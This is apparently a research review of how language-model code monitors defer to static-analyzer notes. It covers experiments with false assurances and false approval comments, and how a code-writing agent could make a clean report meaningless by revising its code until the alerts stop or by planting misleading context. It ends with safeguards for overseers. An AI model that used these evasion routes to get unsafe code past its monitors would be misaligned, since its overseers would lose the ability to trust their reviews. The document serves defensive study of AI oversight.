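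The prediction held. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). It was positive in six of the seven models, and five models had individual intervals that excluded zero. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

The seven models came from four Chinese companies and ran with reasoning switched off. They audited the same 187 pairs as the first four configurations, so the replication shows that the pattern extends to other models but provides little evidence about other code.

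kimi-k2.6 was the exception. With relevant true notes it flagged 79% of the functions and correctly cleared only 22% of the patched ones, and neither kind of false note moved it much. It also failed to give a verdict in 24 of its 369 answers. A monitor like this resists false assurances, but only because it flags nearly everything, and its flags say little about which code is vulnerable.

Turning on reasoning had a similar effect in DeepSeek's flash model. The version without reasoning (deepseek-chat) judged 36% of functions vulnerable when given no notes, and the reasoning version (deepseek-flash) judged 69% vulnerable. False assurances did not lower the reasoning version's detection, but it disputed them in only 14% of its answers, half as often as the version without reasoning. It seems to have resisted them mainly because it readily flags code, and checking the notes seems to have contributed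 little. The reasoning ran at a low setting, and a higher one might have led the model to check the notes more.

### Whether the models checked the notes

A simple text rule searched the answers for statements that a note was wrong or didn't match the code. By this count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms (78 of 97) and 28% of the false assurances (23 of 83). Six of the seven later models also disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. For example, kimi-k3 disputed 61% of the alarms and 24% of the assurances.

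The rule misses some disputes, so these rates are too low. Two language models labelled a sample of the answers, and their labels give an estimate that 70% to 81% of false alarms and 43% to 50% of false assurances were disputed. One of the researchers independently labelled 20 of the answers and agreed with both models on every one. The gap is still clear in this better count, but much narrower.

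These counts make general leniency a less likely explanation. If the models had become more lenient when notes clashed with the code, they would have no reason to identify false alarms as wrong so much more often than false assurances. The wording of their answers also fits this reading, since models usually quoted the check that a false alarm had reported missing but more often repeated a false assurance as fact.

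qwen-plus is a useful exception because it disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, 45% against 36%. In 35 of the 37 answers where it disputed an assurance, it correctly called the function vulnerable. On these functions false assurances did not lower its detection, as we'd expect if checking protects a model. It was also inclined to flag most functions, however, so checking may not deserve all the credit. When it disputed a false alarm, it still flagged the patched function in 14 of 35 cases.

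The models may have accepted false assurances because they didn't check them or because they couldn't refute them. To find out which, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same notes in a separate prompt that asked it to check each claim against the code.

| Claims | Number | Refuted by deepseek-chat |
|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 251 | 76% |
| False alarms | 428 | 79% |
| True "holds here" claims | 203 | 2% |
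| True concerns | 488 | 45% |

When asked directly, the model refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms, and it rarely rejected a true guarantee. An earlier experiment suggests that it can read code well. When deepseek-chat worked out what short Python programs would print, none of its 337 checkable claims about the programs' structure was wrong. The researchers conclude that the model can refute most false assurances, and that it misses them during an audit mainly because it doesn't check them.

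The last row of the table shows that the model rejected nearly half of the analyzer's correct warnings, so some of its success against false alarms comes from a general tendency to reject warnings. A monitor with this tendency would clear patched functions more often, but it would also dismiss accurate warnings about real flaws.

### Looking for a check that isn't there

Liu and Gao tentatively attribute the asymmetry to how the model searches: it looks for the check after an alarm but stops looking after an assurance. They also mention that models trained to be agreeable may accept statements that reduce their work, and that a prompt about security may make alarms stand out.

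A rival explanation is that confirming a check is missing is harder than confirming it is present. The model can refute a false alarm by finding one line that contains the check, but it has to rule out every line to conclude that a function is vulnerable despite an assurance.

Language models are also bad at noticing missing information in other settings. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines deleted, and asked which lines were gone. For changes to software on GitHub, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick had F1 scores between 29% and 36%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the same models scored at least 86%. The researchers suspect that a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to each other, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking each deletion with a placeholder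 raised scores considerably. These models are more than a year old, so the difference between detecting deletions and insertions may have narrowed.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested eight ways of prompting a model to judge them. The models scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (guessing would achieve 50%). Rewording the question didn't make the models usable as judges. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped, but the best version still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

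A missing bounds check is also an omission, which would help explain why models find such flaws hard to detect with or without an analyzer. It explains less about the false assurances, because they gave the exact location to check. In the separate checking task, the prompt even listed a cited line that doesn't contain the check as an example of a refuted claim. The model could reject the gpac assurance by reading line 12, without searching the rest of the function. The 76% therefore measures how well the model can check a citation, which is easier than establishing that a check is absent.

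Other details of the checking task also support the rival explanation. The 79% refutation rate for false alarms is an average over alarms constructed in different ways. The model refuted 93% of the alarms that reused a concern the patch had resolved and all of those that denied a real check near the fix, but only 70% of those that denied a check on an arbitrary operation. The first two groups are the fairer comparison with false assurances, which also concern operations near the fix. The model refuted 76% of false assurances, a clearly lower rate than for either group.

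The same gap appears when we count functions instead of claims. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm on 48 of the patched functions and every false assurance on 36 of the vulnerable ones, a difference of 21 points. By the labelling models' count, the gap in the ordinary audits was about 20 to 40 points. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they are close enough that the difficulty of refuting false assurances may explain more of the asymmetry than the researchers allow. Their own explanation is probably partly right too, and the checking test covered only one model.

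The two explanations predict different effects from a clean report. If the main problem is that it is hard to establish that code has no flaws, a report of "0 findings" should do little extra harm, because a monitor with no report faces the same difficulty. If an assurance causes misses by ending the monitor's search, a clean report will cause them too, to the extent that the monitor treats it as an assurance.

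### What the experiment implies about silence

Liu and Gao tested reports that omitted the flaw. In the "other true notes" condition, the analyzer's list included concerns about other operations but not the one the developers later fixed. A model that took the list as complete would treat the unlisted operation as fine. Compared with no notes, accuracy was unchanged for deepseek-chat and rose by 1 point for deepseek-flash.

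The condition with all true notes had many similar gaps, because the analyzer reported something near the fix in only 189 of the 374 functions. Accuracy barely changed in that condition either. Both results are evidence against the idea that models relax about whatever a report leaves out.

These figures are weak evidence, though, because they combine vulnerable and patched functions. If a model became less willing to flag anything, its lower detection rate and fewer false positives could cancel out. Every note in the "other true notes" condition also contained a concern, which may have kept the model suspicious of the whole function, whereas "0 findings", if it has any effect, makes the model less suspicious.

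A small pilot gives some reason to worry that a model relaxes after working through an analyzer's notes. deepseek-chat audited 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. A pair counted as correct only if the model flagged the first and cleared the second. It judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the same notes were presented as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it called more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. This resembles the behavior of the film readers who may have stopped searching a mammogram too early. But flipping a coin for each function would get 7 or 8 of the 30 pairs right on average, so none of these scores is far from chance.

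If finishing a list leads a model to treat the review as done, an empty list might have the same effect, since it leaves nothing to do. It might equally have no effect, because the model hasn't done any work that resembles a review. The pilot doesn't show which is true, and its checklist was an instruction as well as a report.

The closest Liu and Gao came to testing silence was a version of the notes with every "holds here" line deleted. This should have removed the invented guarantees too, leaving the vulnerable operation on the list with no concern beside it. deepseek-chat found no more of the vulnerable functions than when the false guarantees were present. Perhaps an operation listed without a concern reassures the model as much as an explicit guarantee does. Or perhaps neither reassures it much, and the problem in both cases is that the notes lack the true concern that pointed to the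 flaw. Comparing both versions of the notes against no notes at all, on the same 83 functions, would help separate these possibilities.

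## A benchmark where false approvals failed and analyzer findings helped

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, put false claims of a security review into the comments of vulnerable programs and found almost no effect on eight models, although other studies have found that reassurance makes models miss flaws. Four of the models seemed to detect slightly more flaws when they also received true alerts from a static analyzer to check. Thornton did not test reports in which the analyzer found nothing.

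### False approvals in code comments

Thornton wrote 100 programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known vulnerability. Most are 15 to 60 lines long. Each program came in several versions that differed only in their comments, including one with no comments. In the main hostile version, the comments claimed that a security team had approved the code, cited an invented ticket number, said a firewall already checked the input, and told the reviewer not to report the flaw.

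The models were prompted to identify vulnerabilities. In the table, "lost" counts the programs whose flaw the model detected without comments but missed with the false approval, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Model | Detected, no comments → false approval | Lost | Gained | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% → 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% → 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
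| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% → 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% → 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% → 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% → 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% → 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% → 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

Detection moved by at most about 5 points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant. The *p* values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the programs where the result changed. For DeepSeek Chat, 94 of the 100 results stayed the same, one detection was lost and five were gained. If the comments made no difference, each of the six changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as one to five is

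$$p = 2\left[\binom{6}{0}+\binom{6}{1}\right]\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{6} = \frac{14}{64} \approx 0.219$$

With so few changes, the test can miss a modest effect. Even if a model had lost five detections and gained none, *p* would be 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The totals across all eight models are more informative. With the false approvals, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53 in 773 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because the models all reviewed the same programs, but an average fall of 10 points would have been obvious.

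Some individual missed detections may still matter. Three of the commercial models missed the flaw in one Java program only when it contained comments endorsing the code. The flaw was in a multi-step authorization check, so it resembles the missing permission check in the invoice function.

Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions on the first 30 programs, such as sign-offs from named reviewers and citations of real security standards. Detection was higher than the baseline, mostly because these 30 programs were easier. They included no Java, and when the code had no comments, models detected 98.0% of their flaws, compared with 90.5% for the other 70.

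### Analyzer findings as items to verify

Thornton then tested four defences on four of the commercial models. One defence was to list a static analyzer's findings in the prompt, such as a possible SQL injection at line 15, and have the model verify whether they were true positives. Detection reached 96.9% with this defence, the highest of the four, and the models detected 27 of 57 vulnerabilities that Thornton counts as missed without a defence.

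It is hard to tell how much the findings helped. The table above implies only about 27 misses for these four models under the false approval, not 57. The detection rates for the defences are consistent with about 290 evaluations per model, so they must combine several comment versions of the same programs, including versions that exist only for the 30 easier ones.

Another defence, which warned the model about suspicious comments, recovered none of the 57 missed vulnerabilities, and its own detection rates also work out to exactly 57 misses. Either this defence changed no results, or the 57 misses occurred with it in place and not in undefended models. If 57 is still the right baseline for all 1,160 evaluations, the analyzer findings raised detection from 95.1% to 96.9%, recovering 27 missed vulnerabilities but losing six that had been detected.

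The scoring may also overstate how well this defence works. An answer counted as a detection if it contained any keyword for the program's type of flaw, and the analyzer's finding usually contains one. A model that dismissed the SQL injection alert as a false positive could therefore get credit for detecting the flaw.

The choice of programs matters more than any of this for the question of clean reports. Thornton used Bandit, ESLint's security plugins and SpotBugs to confirm that static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the benchmark. The findings in the prompt therefore pointed to real faults, and a model that accepted them all would have scored 100%. No prompt paired vulnerable code with a clean report. The benchmark also had no safe programs, so the study didn't measure false positives, and a model could have scored well by listing flaws indiscriminately.

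The analyzers' complete coverage is surprising, since the benchmark includes a timing attack and several authorization flaws. On RiskyPy, whose creators also used analyzers to select tasks, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit still missed between 6% and 20% of the insecure programs. Perhaps some of Thornton's alerts concerned something other than the planted flaw. Those cases would be the most interesting here, but the published results don't separate them.

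### Why the results conflict

In other studies, reassurance lowered detection much more. GPT-4o-mini almost stopped flagging vulnerable files when the prompt said they were bug-free, and false assurances in analyzer notes lowered detection by up to 19 points. The results seem to conflict less for the three models tested by both Thornton and Shahriar et al.

| Model | Thornton: no comments → false approval | Shahriar and colleagues: no cue → "marked SAFE" |
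|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 92% | 92% → 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 72% → 71% | 52% → 28% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini hardly changed in either study. Only Llama 3.3 behaved very differently between the two, and it is the same model in both, so newer models can't explain the conflict. Recent models can also be affected, since Liu and Gao measured a significant drop in a Qwen model released in July 2026.

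High baseline detection rates also don't explain why the false approvals failed. A model that detects 95% of flaws can still get much worse, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 97%. The three open-weight models in Thornton's study started at 53% to 72% and were no easier to fool than the commercial ones.

A better candidate explanation is how well the models understood the code. In Shahriar and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 could hardly tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones, so a label could easily change its answer. On Thornton's short programs, it named the right type of flaw 72% of the time. A model that recognizes a flaw may keep reporting it despite a false approval.

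That can't be the whole explanation, though. The open-weight models' results changed in 74 cases, presumably the ones they were unsure about. If false approvals swayed unsure models, most of these changes should have been losses, but 34 were losses and 40 were gains.

Keyword scoring could have hidden some drops in detection. One of the false approvals contains the words "SQL injection", so a model that accepted it and repeated those words would count as having detected the flaw. Only the commented version of a program gives the model those words to repeat, so the scoring errors don't cancel out between the two versions. Thornton argues that they do, because the same keywords apply to both. A check of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments found one that repeated such words, with a confidence interval from 0% to 21%. However, the models had to return their findings in a structured format,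 which left little room to discuss an approval they had accepted.

The source of the claim may matter as well. A comment usually comes from the person who wrote the code, so a reviewer has good reason to distrust it. Shahriar and colleagues instead attributed the verdict to an automated analysis. Thornton's comment also included an order not to report a named flaw, which looks suspicious and reveals what to look for. But Liu and Gao cite *ALIBI*, an attack by Wu and Nita-Rotaru that did evade language-model detectors by using fabricated safety claims in comments.

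There is less evidence on whether code length matters. Liu and Gao measured the 11-point drop for deepseek-chat on functions of up to 150 lines. On another set, with functions of up to 300 lines and more types of flaw, the drop was 9 points and not significant. The effect was no larger on the longer code, but neither set shows what happens on programs as short and simple as Thornton's.

The published results therefore rule out model age and high baselines as general explanations, but they don't show whether difficulty, scoring or the source of the claim matters. A follow-up could present Thornton's false approvals as analyzer notes on the same 100 programs and have people grade the answers. If detection then fell, the cause would be the source of the claim or the keyword scoring, and having people regrade the original answers would show which.

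### Tests with a real analyzer or program graphs

An older study comes closer to the case of a clean report because it counted only flaws that a real analyzer had missed. Keltek, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Cybersecurity Vulnerability Scanning based on LLM-supported Static Application Security Testing*, ran the analyzer Bearer on files from four deliberately vulnerable web applications. They asked Llama-3-70B to look for vulnerabilities in the files, with or without Bearer's findings in the prompt.

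The model detected 68.9% of the additional vulnerabilities when it had the analyzer's findings. Without them it detected 17.9%, although the precision and F1 score in the same table imply about 28%. Neither rate counts flaws that all the tested methods missed.

So an incomplete report doesn't have to stop a model from looking further. But the prompt with Bearer's findings included an instruction to report only vulnerabilities the analyzer had missed, which is a direct instruction not to relax. The model without the findings wasn't given the list of flaws already found, so it probably spent part of its answer on ones that didn't count. The reports also all listed findings, and every file was vulnerable, so the benchmark didn't test empty reports or safe files.

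In *Representation Matters*, Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) gave a model an analyzer's representation of the program's structure instead of its alerts. This could include a syntax tree, a control-flow graph and a program dependence graph, which shows which values and conditions each statement depends on. In an example from the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the dependence graph shows that the same number reaches both a size check and the memory allocation that the check should protect.

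The researchers asked qwen3.6-plus to judge 107 C and C++ functions, 55 of them vulnerable, and varied what it saw.

| Input | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Source code | 53.5% |
| Source code and dependence graph | 65.7% |
| Source code, syntax tree and both graphs | 73.5% |
| Syntax tree and dependence graph, no source code | 83.2% |

Some of this gain may come from the length of the prompts. The researchers capped prompts at 50,000 characters and shortened 44% of the source-only ones to fit. They removed worked examples first, so those prompts often contained fewer examples. Each result also comes from a single run of one model.

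The experiment suggests that an analyzer's description of the code can help a monitor. But a graph contains no verdict or list of alerts, so the experiment can't show how a monitor reacts when the analyzer reports nothing. The paper also doesn't give separate results for vulnerable and safe functions under each input, so a shift toward calling code safe or vulnerable would be hard to see.

### A direct test of clean reports

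No published study appears to have compared a monitor's verdicts on vulnerable code that a production analyzer missed, with and without the analyzer's clean report. Liu and Gao list production analyzers as future work.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) is a useful model for the design. It compared agents that received accurate tool feedback, misleading feedback or no feedback on the same tasks. Persistent misleading feedback could leave agents worse off than no feedback, which a study without the no-feedback condition would have missed.

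A test of clean reports would need at least these four inputs for every piece of code:

| Input | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Code only | Measures detection without an analyzer |
| Code, tool name and "results pending" | Measures the effect of mentioning an analyzer |
| Code, tool name and "0 findings" | Measures the effect of the clean result, compared with "pending" |
| The same clean report with a list of what the rules do and don't cover | Shows whether the monitor relaxes only about flaws the rules cover |

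The last input matters because models sometimes credit a tool with checks it never made. In one case from *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that doesn't check whether someone could have been in the recorded places at the recorded times. It then reported that the timestamps were "verified" and "in full alignment". A monitor might likewise see "0 findings" from a pattern matcher and assume the tool had checked permissions.

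The vulnerable code should include flaws outside the analyzer's rules, such as missing permission checks, and flaws that the rules cover but the analyzer missed, such as the integer overflows that CodeQL failed to flag in *Broken by Default*. If stating the analyzer's coverage works, it should restore detection of flaws outside the rules and have less effect on those the rules cover. The safe controls should be repaired versions of the same code that also receive clean reports. Without them, a monitor that became less likely to flag any code would look the same as one that had stopped searching for flaws.

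Suitable code already exists. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep missed the known vulnerabilities in all four WordPress plugins it scanned, and for one plugin it reported nothing. A language model found three of the four vulnerabilities, though not on every attempt. The monitor must be able to find a flaw without the report, because a clean report can't cause it to miss a flaw it would have missed anyway.

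The researchers would have to run the analyzer on complete projects before extracting the functions. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) tested an analyzer on partial code, where it detected 6.3% of command injections and 1.4% of null-pointer errors. Many clean reports on isolated functions would result from missing context, and a monitor given this information should ignore them.

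The programs that Lunghi and colleagues collected are another good source, because tests rather than an analyzer determined which were secure. Semgrep and Bandit raised no alert on 206 of DeepSeek's insecure SecEvalPlus programs and 129 of its secure ones. A clean report from these tools lowers the chance that one of these programs is insecure by only half a percentage point, so almost any clear fall in the monitor's detection rate would be more than the report justifies. But the monitor wouldn't have information about how weak the tools are on this code, so a fifth input could state their measured miss rate. If detection still fell, that would be much stronger evidence of anchoring.

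Such a test would need more code than Thornton used. In the three open-weight models, about a quarter of the results changed between the two versions of a program, though most of the changes cancelled out. With that much noise, a study would need roughly 190 vulnerable programs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop, and roughly 780 for a 5-point drop. Lunghi and colleagues' 206 programs would be just enough to detect the 10-point drop if they were independent, but they include several solutions to the same tasks. Running the monitor several times on each program and averaging the results would reduce the noise.

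## When the author of the code can influence the report

A test like that would measure how a monitor reacts to a clean report that the code's author did not influence. But the author may be an AI agent that runs the analyzer itself before anyone reviews its work. If monitors relax after a clean report, an agent trying to get unsafe code accepted has a reason to obtain one.

A model that writes code could benefit from a monitor that relaxes after a clean report if the model's code falls outside the analyzer's coverage, if the model can revise the code against the same analyzer before submitting it, or if the model can affect the report or other text that the monitor could mistake for a report.

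Gaps in coverage and revision against the analyzer also arise with honest agents. The invoice function gets the same clean report whether the developer forgot the permission check or left it out on purpose. Revising code in response to the analyzer is now a standard product feature. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes an agent that checks its new code with CodeQL and tries to resolve any problems before it finishes the pull request, the proposed change that others review. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced the same checks, on by default, for other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI Codex.

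GitHub credits these checks with preventing "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities". It doesn't explain how it counted them, and a program can stay insecure after its alerts disappear.

A clean report is weaker evidence that code is safe when the author is trying to evade the analyzer. In the earlier example with two types of flaw, the analyzer caught 90% of injection flaws but only 10% of missing permission checks, and a clean report lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5.5%. If the author knew this and introduced only flaws of the second type, a clean report would lower the chance only to 9.5%. Detection rates measured on accidental flaws therefore overstate how many of such an author's flaws the analyzer would catch.

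### How repeated revision drains a clean report of information

Suppose an author keeps rewriting an unsafe change until the analyzer reports nothing, but never fixes the flaw. If the analyzer flags each unsafe version with probability *r*, independently of the other versions, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is

$$1 - r^k$$

With *r* = 0.5, as in the earlier example, an author who tries five versions has about a 97% chance of getting a clean report. The table applies this to the example's 1,000 changes, 100 of them unsafe. The analyzer flags 5% of safe versions, and authors also revise safe code after a false alarm.

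| Versions allowed | Unsafe changes that get a clean report | Chance of unsafe code after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 9.7% |

With five versions allowed, nearly every change ends up with a clean report, so a clean report lowers the chance that a change is unsafe only from 10% to 9.7%. If only unsafe changes were revised, and false alarms on safe code were left alone, a clean report would instead raise the chance to 10.2%, making it very weak evidence that the code is unsafe.

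An overseer can learn much more from the history of the analyzer runs than from the final result. With five versions allowed, 997 of the 1,000 changes end up clean. Of these, 905 passed on the first run, and 5.5% of those 905 are unsafe. The other 92 passed only after revision, and about half are unsafe. GitHub records details of the analysis and the agent's responses in a session log, which could help an overseer tell the two groups apart.

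Real revisions are not independent, because each version of a program usually resembles the last. A rule that matched once tends to match again, while a flaw that no rule covers passes on the first attempt. In the extreme case, the analyzer always flags half of the unsafe changes and never flags the other half. Its average detection rate is still 50%, but rewriting never gets a flagged change through, so the chance of unsafe code after a clean report is about 5.3% however many versions the author tries. The mix of injection flaws and missing permission checks falls between this case and full independence. If versions are independent within each type, the chance after five versions is 7.3%.

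Lunghi and colleagues found that many alerts persist after rewriting. On RiskyPy, their Steering method could make a model rewrite its code up to five times. The rule that had interrupted the model still matched the final program in 26% of cases for DeepSeek and in 32% and 35% for the two Qwen models. If the versions were independent and *r* = 0.5, only about 3% of alerts would remain after five. The comparison is rough because some of these alerts were false alarms about something the task required.

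The calculation also leaves out two things a real author can do. An author who reads the alert can aim the rewrite at the flagged line, which makes a clean report easier to get than the formula implies. An author can also fix the flaw, as an honest agent would try to do.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with FDSP, which revises a finished program until the analyzer reports nothing, suggest that both happen. Semgrep flagged 54 of the model's 73 RiskyPy programs before revision and one afterwards. GPT-5.1 judged 38 of the programs insecure before revision and 22 afterwards. Revision apparently removed some real flaws, although the number of working programs also fell, from 53 to 34. But with only one program still flagged, Semgrep's reports could hardly help a monitor find the 22 that GPT-5.1 judged insecure.

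The same reasoning applies to the monitor. GitHub's agent also gets a review from another language-model tool, Copilot code review, before it finishes. If the overseer later uses that tool as the monitor, the agent has already revised its code using feedback from both the analyzer and the monitor, so the monitor's approval also means less.

### Evidence from deliberate deception

Experiments with deliberate deception have mostly tested text that a code author can put in front of the monitor. Alexopoulos and colleagues report that false context hid real vulnerabilities from model-based review pipelines in 32 of 33 cases. Another attack, cited by Liu and Gao, also used false context to get vulnerable code past language-model detectors. But Thornton's false approvals had almost no effect, so false context does not always work.

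These experiments provide little evidence about an agent that obtains a genuine clean report, either because its code falls outside the analyzer's coverage or because it revised the code until the alerts stopped. In those cases the monitor has no false statement to catch, so even one that is good at spotting lies could give the report too much weight.

### Safeguards on how the report is produced and delivered

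An overseer can take four precautions. The table shows which of the three conditions each one addresses.

| Safeguard | Code outside the analyzer's coverage | Revision against the same analyzer | Influence over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer runs the analyzer on the exact submitted version | No | No | Yes |
| The report arrives through a channel the author cannot write to | No | No | Yes |
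| The report lists suppressions and skipped files | Partly | No | Yes |
| Some checks stay undisclosed | Partly | Yes | No |

Running the analyzer on the exact submitted version prevents a report on different code from being used in its place. It also guards against honest mistakes, such as relying on a clean report from the morning when someone added a line at noon. Liu and Gao warn that an incorrect guarantee is likely to carry over into the model's verdict, whether it comes from a faulty analysis, an out-of-date result or an adversary.

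Code hosting services already handle human approvals this way. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can cancel an approval when someone later edits the proposed change. It can also require a change to be up to date with the main code before merging, because checks that passed on the change alone may fail once it is combined with other people's work. An overseer could apply both rules to analyzer reports by recording which version of the code each report covers and discarding the report when the code changes.

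The code can also change after review. According to SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users, weaknesses along this route undermine confidence that "the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned". In the SolarWinds attack, one of SLSA's examples, the attacker compromised the system that built the software and added malicious behavior during each build. An analyzer that scanned only the source code would have missed it.

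A separate delivery channel matters because people with write access to a project can often report results too. On GitHub, test and analysis results appear as status checks, and anyone with write access can set the state of any check. A project can name one application as the expected source of a required check, and GitHub then blocks the merge if anyone else set the result. GitHub also limits its own agent to pushing to a single branch and does not let it approve or merge its own work.

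These rules protect the decision to merge, but they don't control everything the monitor reads. Copilot's agent summarizes its actions in the pull request, including what it did about problems the tools found. This summary is the author's account, although an honest agent has no reason to misreport any of this. The overseer should deliver the analyzer's report separately and treat any result mentioned in the author's text as the author's claim.

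The report also has to list what the analyzer left out. A suppression tells the analyzer to ignore a particular alert, and developers normally use it for false alarms they have already investigated. Bhat, in *Exclude suppressions reported by semgrep in the artifact*, proposed a change at GitLab, another code hosting company, that leaves suppressed Semgrep alerts out of the report unless the suppression is still under review or a reviewer has rejected it. This helps developers who don't want to see the same false alarm every day, but a monitor reading the shortened report cannot distinguish code that raised no alerts from code whose alerts someone suppressed.

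Skipped work can be just as hard to see. GitHub's *Status checks* explains that a skipped job has the status "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the project requires that check. A monitor that receives only this status could mistake an analysis that never ran for one that found nothing. A report reading "0 findings, 2 suppressed, 3 files skipped" would avoid both problems and reveal part of the coverage gap. It would not reveal flaws in the analyzed files that the analyzer has no rule for.

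Of the four measures, only undisclosed checks address revision. Suppose authors could try up to five versions of their code against one analyzer, so that a clean report from it leaves a 9.7% chance that the code is unsafe. The overseer then runs a second analyzer that the authors could not consult, with the same error rates and independent results. A clean report from the second analyzer lowers the chance to 5.4%, almost as low as a clean report from the first would have put it without revision.

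The second analyzer has to check for different things, though. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks. When DeepSeek revised its RiskyPy programs using only Semgrep's alerts, the share that Semgrep flagged fell from 90.0% to 19.2%, and so did the share that Bandit flagged. An overseer who kept Bandit undisclosed would have learned little from it beyond what Semgrep had already shown.

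GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) describes a setting that would make this possible. Administrators can choose which tools the agent runs, so they could remove CodeQL from the agent's own checks and run it only after submission. GitHub offers the setting for other reasons, such as projects where CodeQL takes a long time. The drawback is that an honest agent would submit flaws it could have fixed with CodeQL's help. The benefit also shrinks if the overseer returns every alert and accepts a new version, because the author can then revise against the undisclosed analyzer too. To limit this, an overseer could use one set of checks for feedback and a different set for the final decision.

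Even with all four precautions, an authentic clean report can be badly incomplete. SLSA can help establish where software came from and whether anyone tampered with it, but according to its specification, this does not show whether the developers followed secure coding practices. The same limit applies to analyzer reports. A clean report from Semgrep and Bandit was almost no evidence that a SecEvalPlus program was secure, and delivering the report more securely would not change that.

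Sending the analyzer's report through a trusted channel might even increase the monitor's deference to it. In the arithmetic experiments by Yang and colleagues, models accepted wrong results from a tool they had called far more often than from the user. If code monitors behave similarly, an overseer who makes the analyzer's report look more official should also tell the monitor which kinds of flaw the analyzer cannot detect.

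## Ways of presenting analyzer output that reduce deference

Telling a monitor what an analyzer can't detect is one way to present the analyzer's output. Liu and Gao tested eight presentations of the same notes on functions from PrimeVul, looking for one that would make false assurances less misleading without making true notes less useful. One of the eight passed a test on new code, and it clearly helped only one of the two models they tried. All eight used notes that made specific claims, so applying the results to a report with no findings takes some guesswork.

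### Eight presentations of the same notes

The table shows how each presentation changed deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions when the notes contained false assurances. The researchers compared the first four on their main set of 187 pairs and the last four on a separate development set of 237 pairs.

| Presentation | What the model receives | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quote before relying | An instruction to treat notes as unverified and to quote the relevant code before using one | +11 points |
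| Claims to verify | "To verify: the tool reports" added in place of "holds here" | +18 points |
| No guarantees | Only the operations and the concerns | None |
| Cited lines printed | The source text of every line that a note cites | None |
| Refuted claims withheld | Only the notes that a separate check did not refute | +6 points |
| Refuted claims shown ("verify-show") | The same notes, plus a list of the claims that the code contradicts | +13 points |
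| Judge first | No notes until it has given a verdict, then all of them | +5 points |
| Judge first, with verify-show | No notes until it has given a verdict, then the checked ones | +6 points |

Printing the cited lines beside a false assurance did not improve detection, even though the lines contradicted the assurance. In the gpac function, for example, `return -1;` would appear next to the claim that line 12 checks for negative numbers. The models did not use this evidence unless they were prompted to check.

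Deleting the guarantees, so that the model has no assurance to defer to, didn't help either. When the notes were true, it lowered detection by 10 points (*p* = 0.021), so true guarantees help the model find flaws. They may do this by stating exactly what a check covers, which makes the gap easier to notice. This is an inference from the gpac function, where a model that sees a check on `pps_id` in line 11, but not the guarantee that `pps_id` is at most 255, might decide that the concern about negative numbers is mistaken.

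### The gain that did not replicate

Rewording the guarantees as claims to verify seemed to work at first. Detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, as deepseek-chat caught 16 flaws it had previously missed and missed one it had previously caught. The gain remained significant after correction for comparing four presentations (*p* = 0.001). The model detected 75% of flaws with true notes, so merely cancelling the effect of the false assurances would have raised detection to about that rate. The rest of the gain came from luck or from some other effect of the wording.

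Liu and Gao then ran a pre-specified replication on 192 held-out pairs, in which 66 vulnerable functions had false assurances. Detection among these rose only from 38% to 45%, with ten flaws newly caught and five newly missed (*p* = 0.30).

The researchers attribute the smaller gain on the held-out pairs to how they chose the presentation. They had picked the best of four using the same 83 functions on which they measured its effect, and the winner of such a comparison is usually ahead partly by luck. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it less likely that a useless presentation will look effective, but it doesn't shrink an inflated estimate. False assurances had also done less harm on the held-out pairs, which left slightly less to recover.

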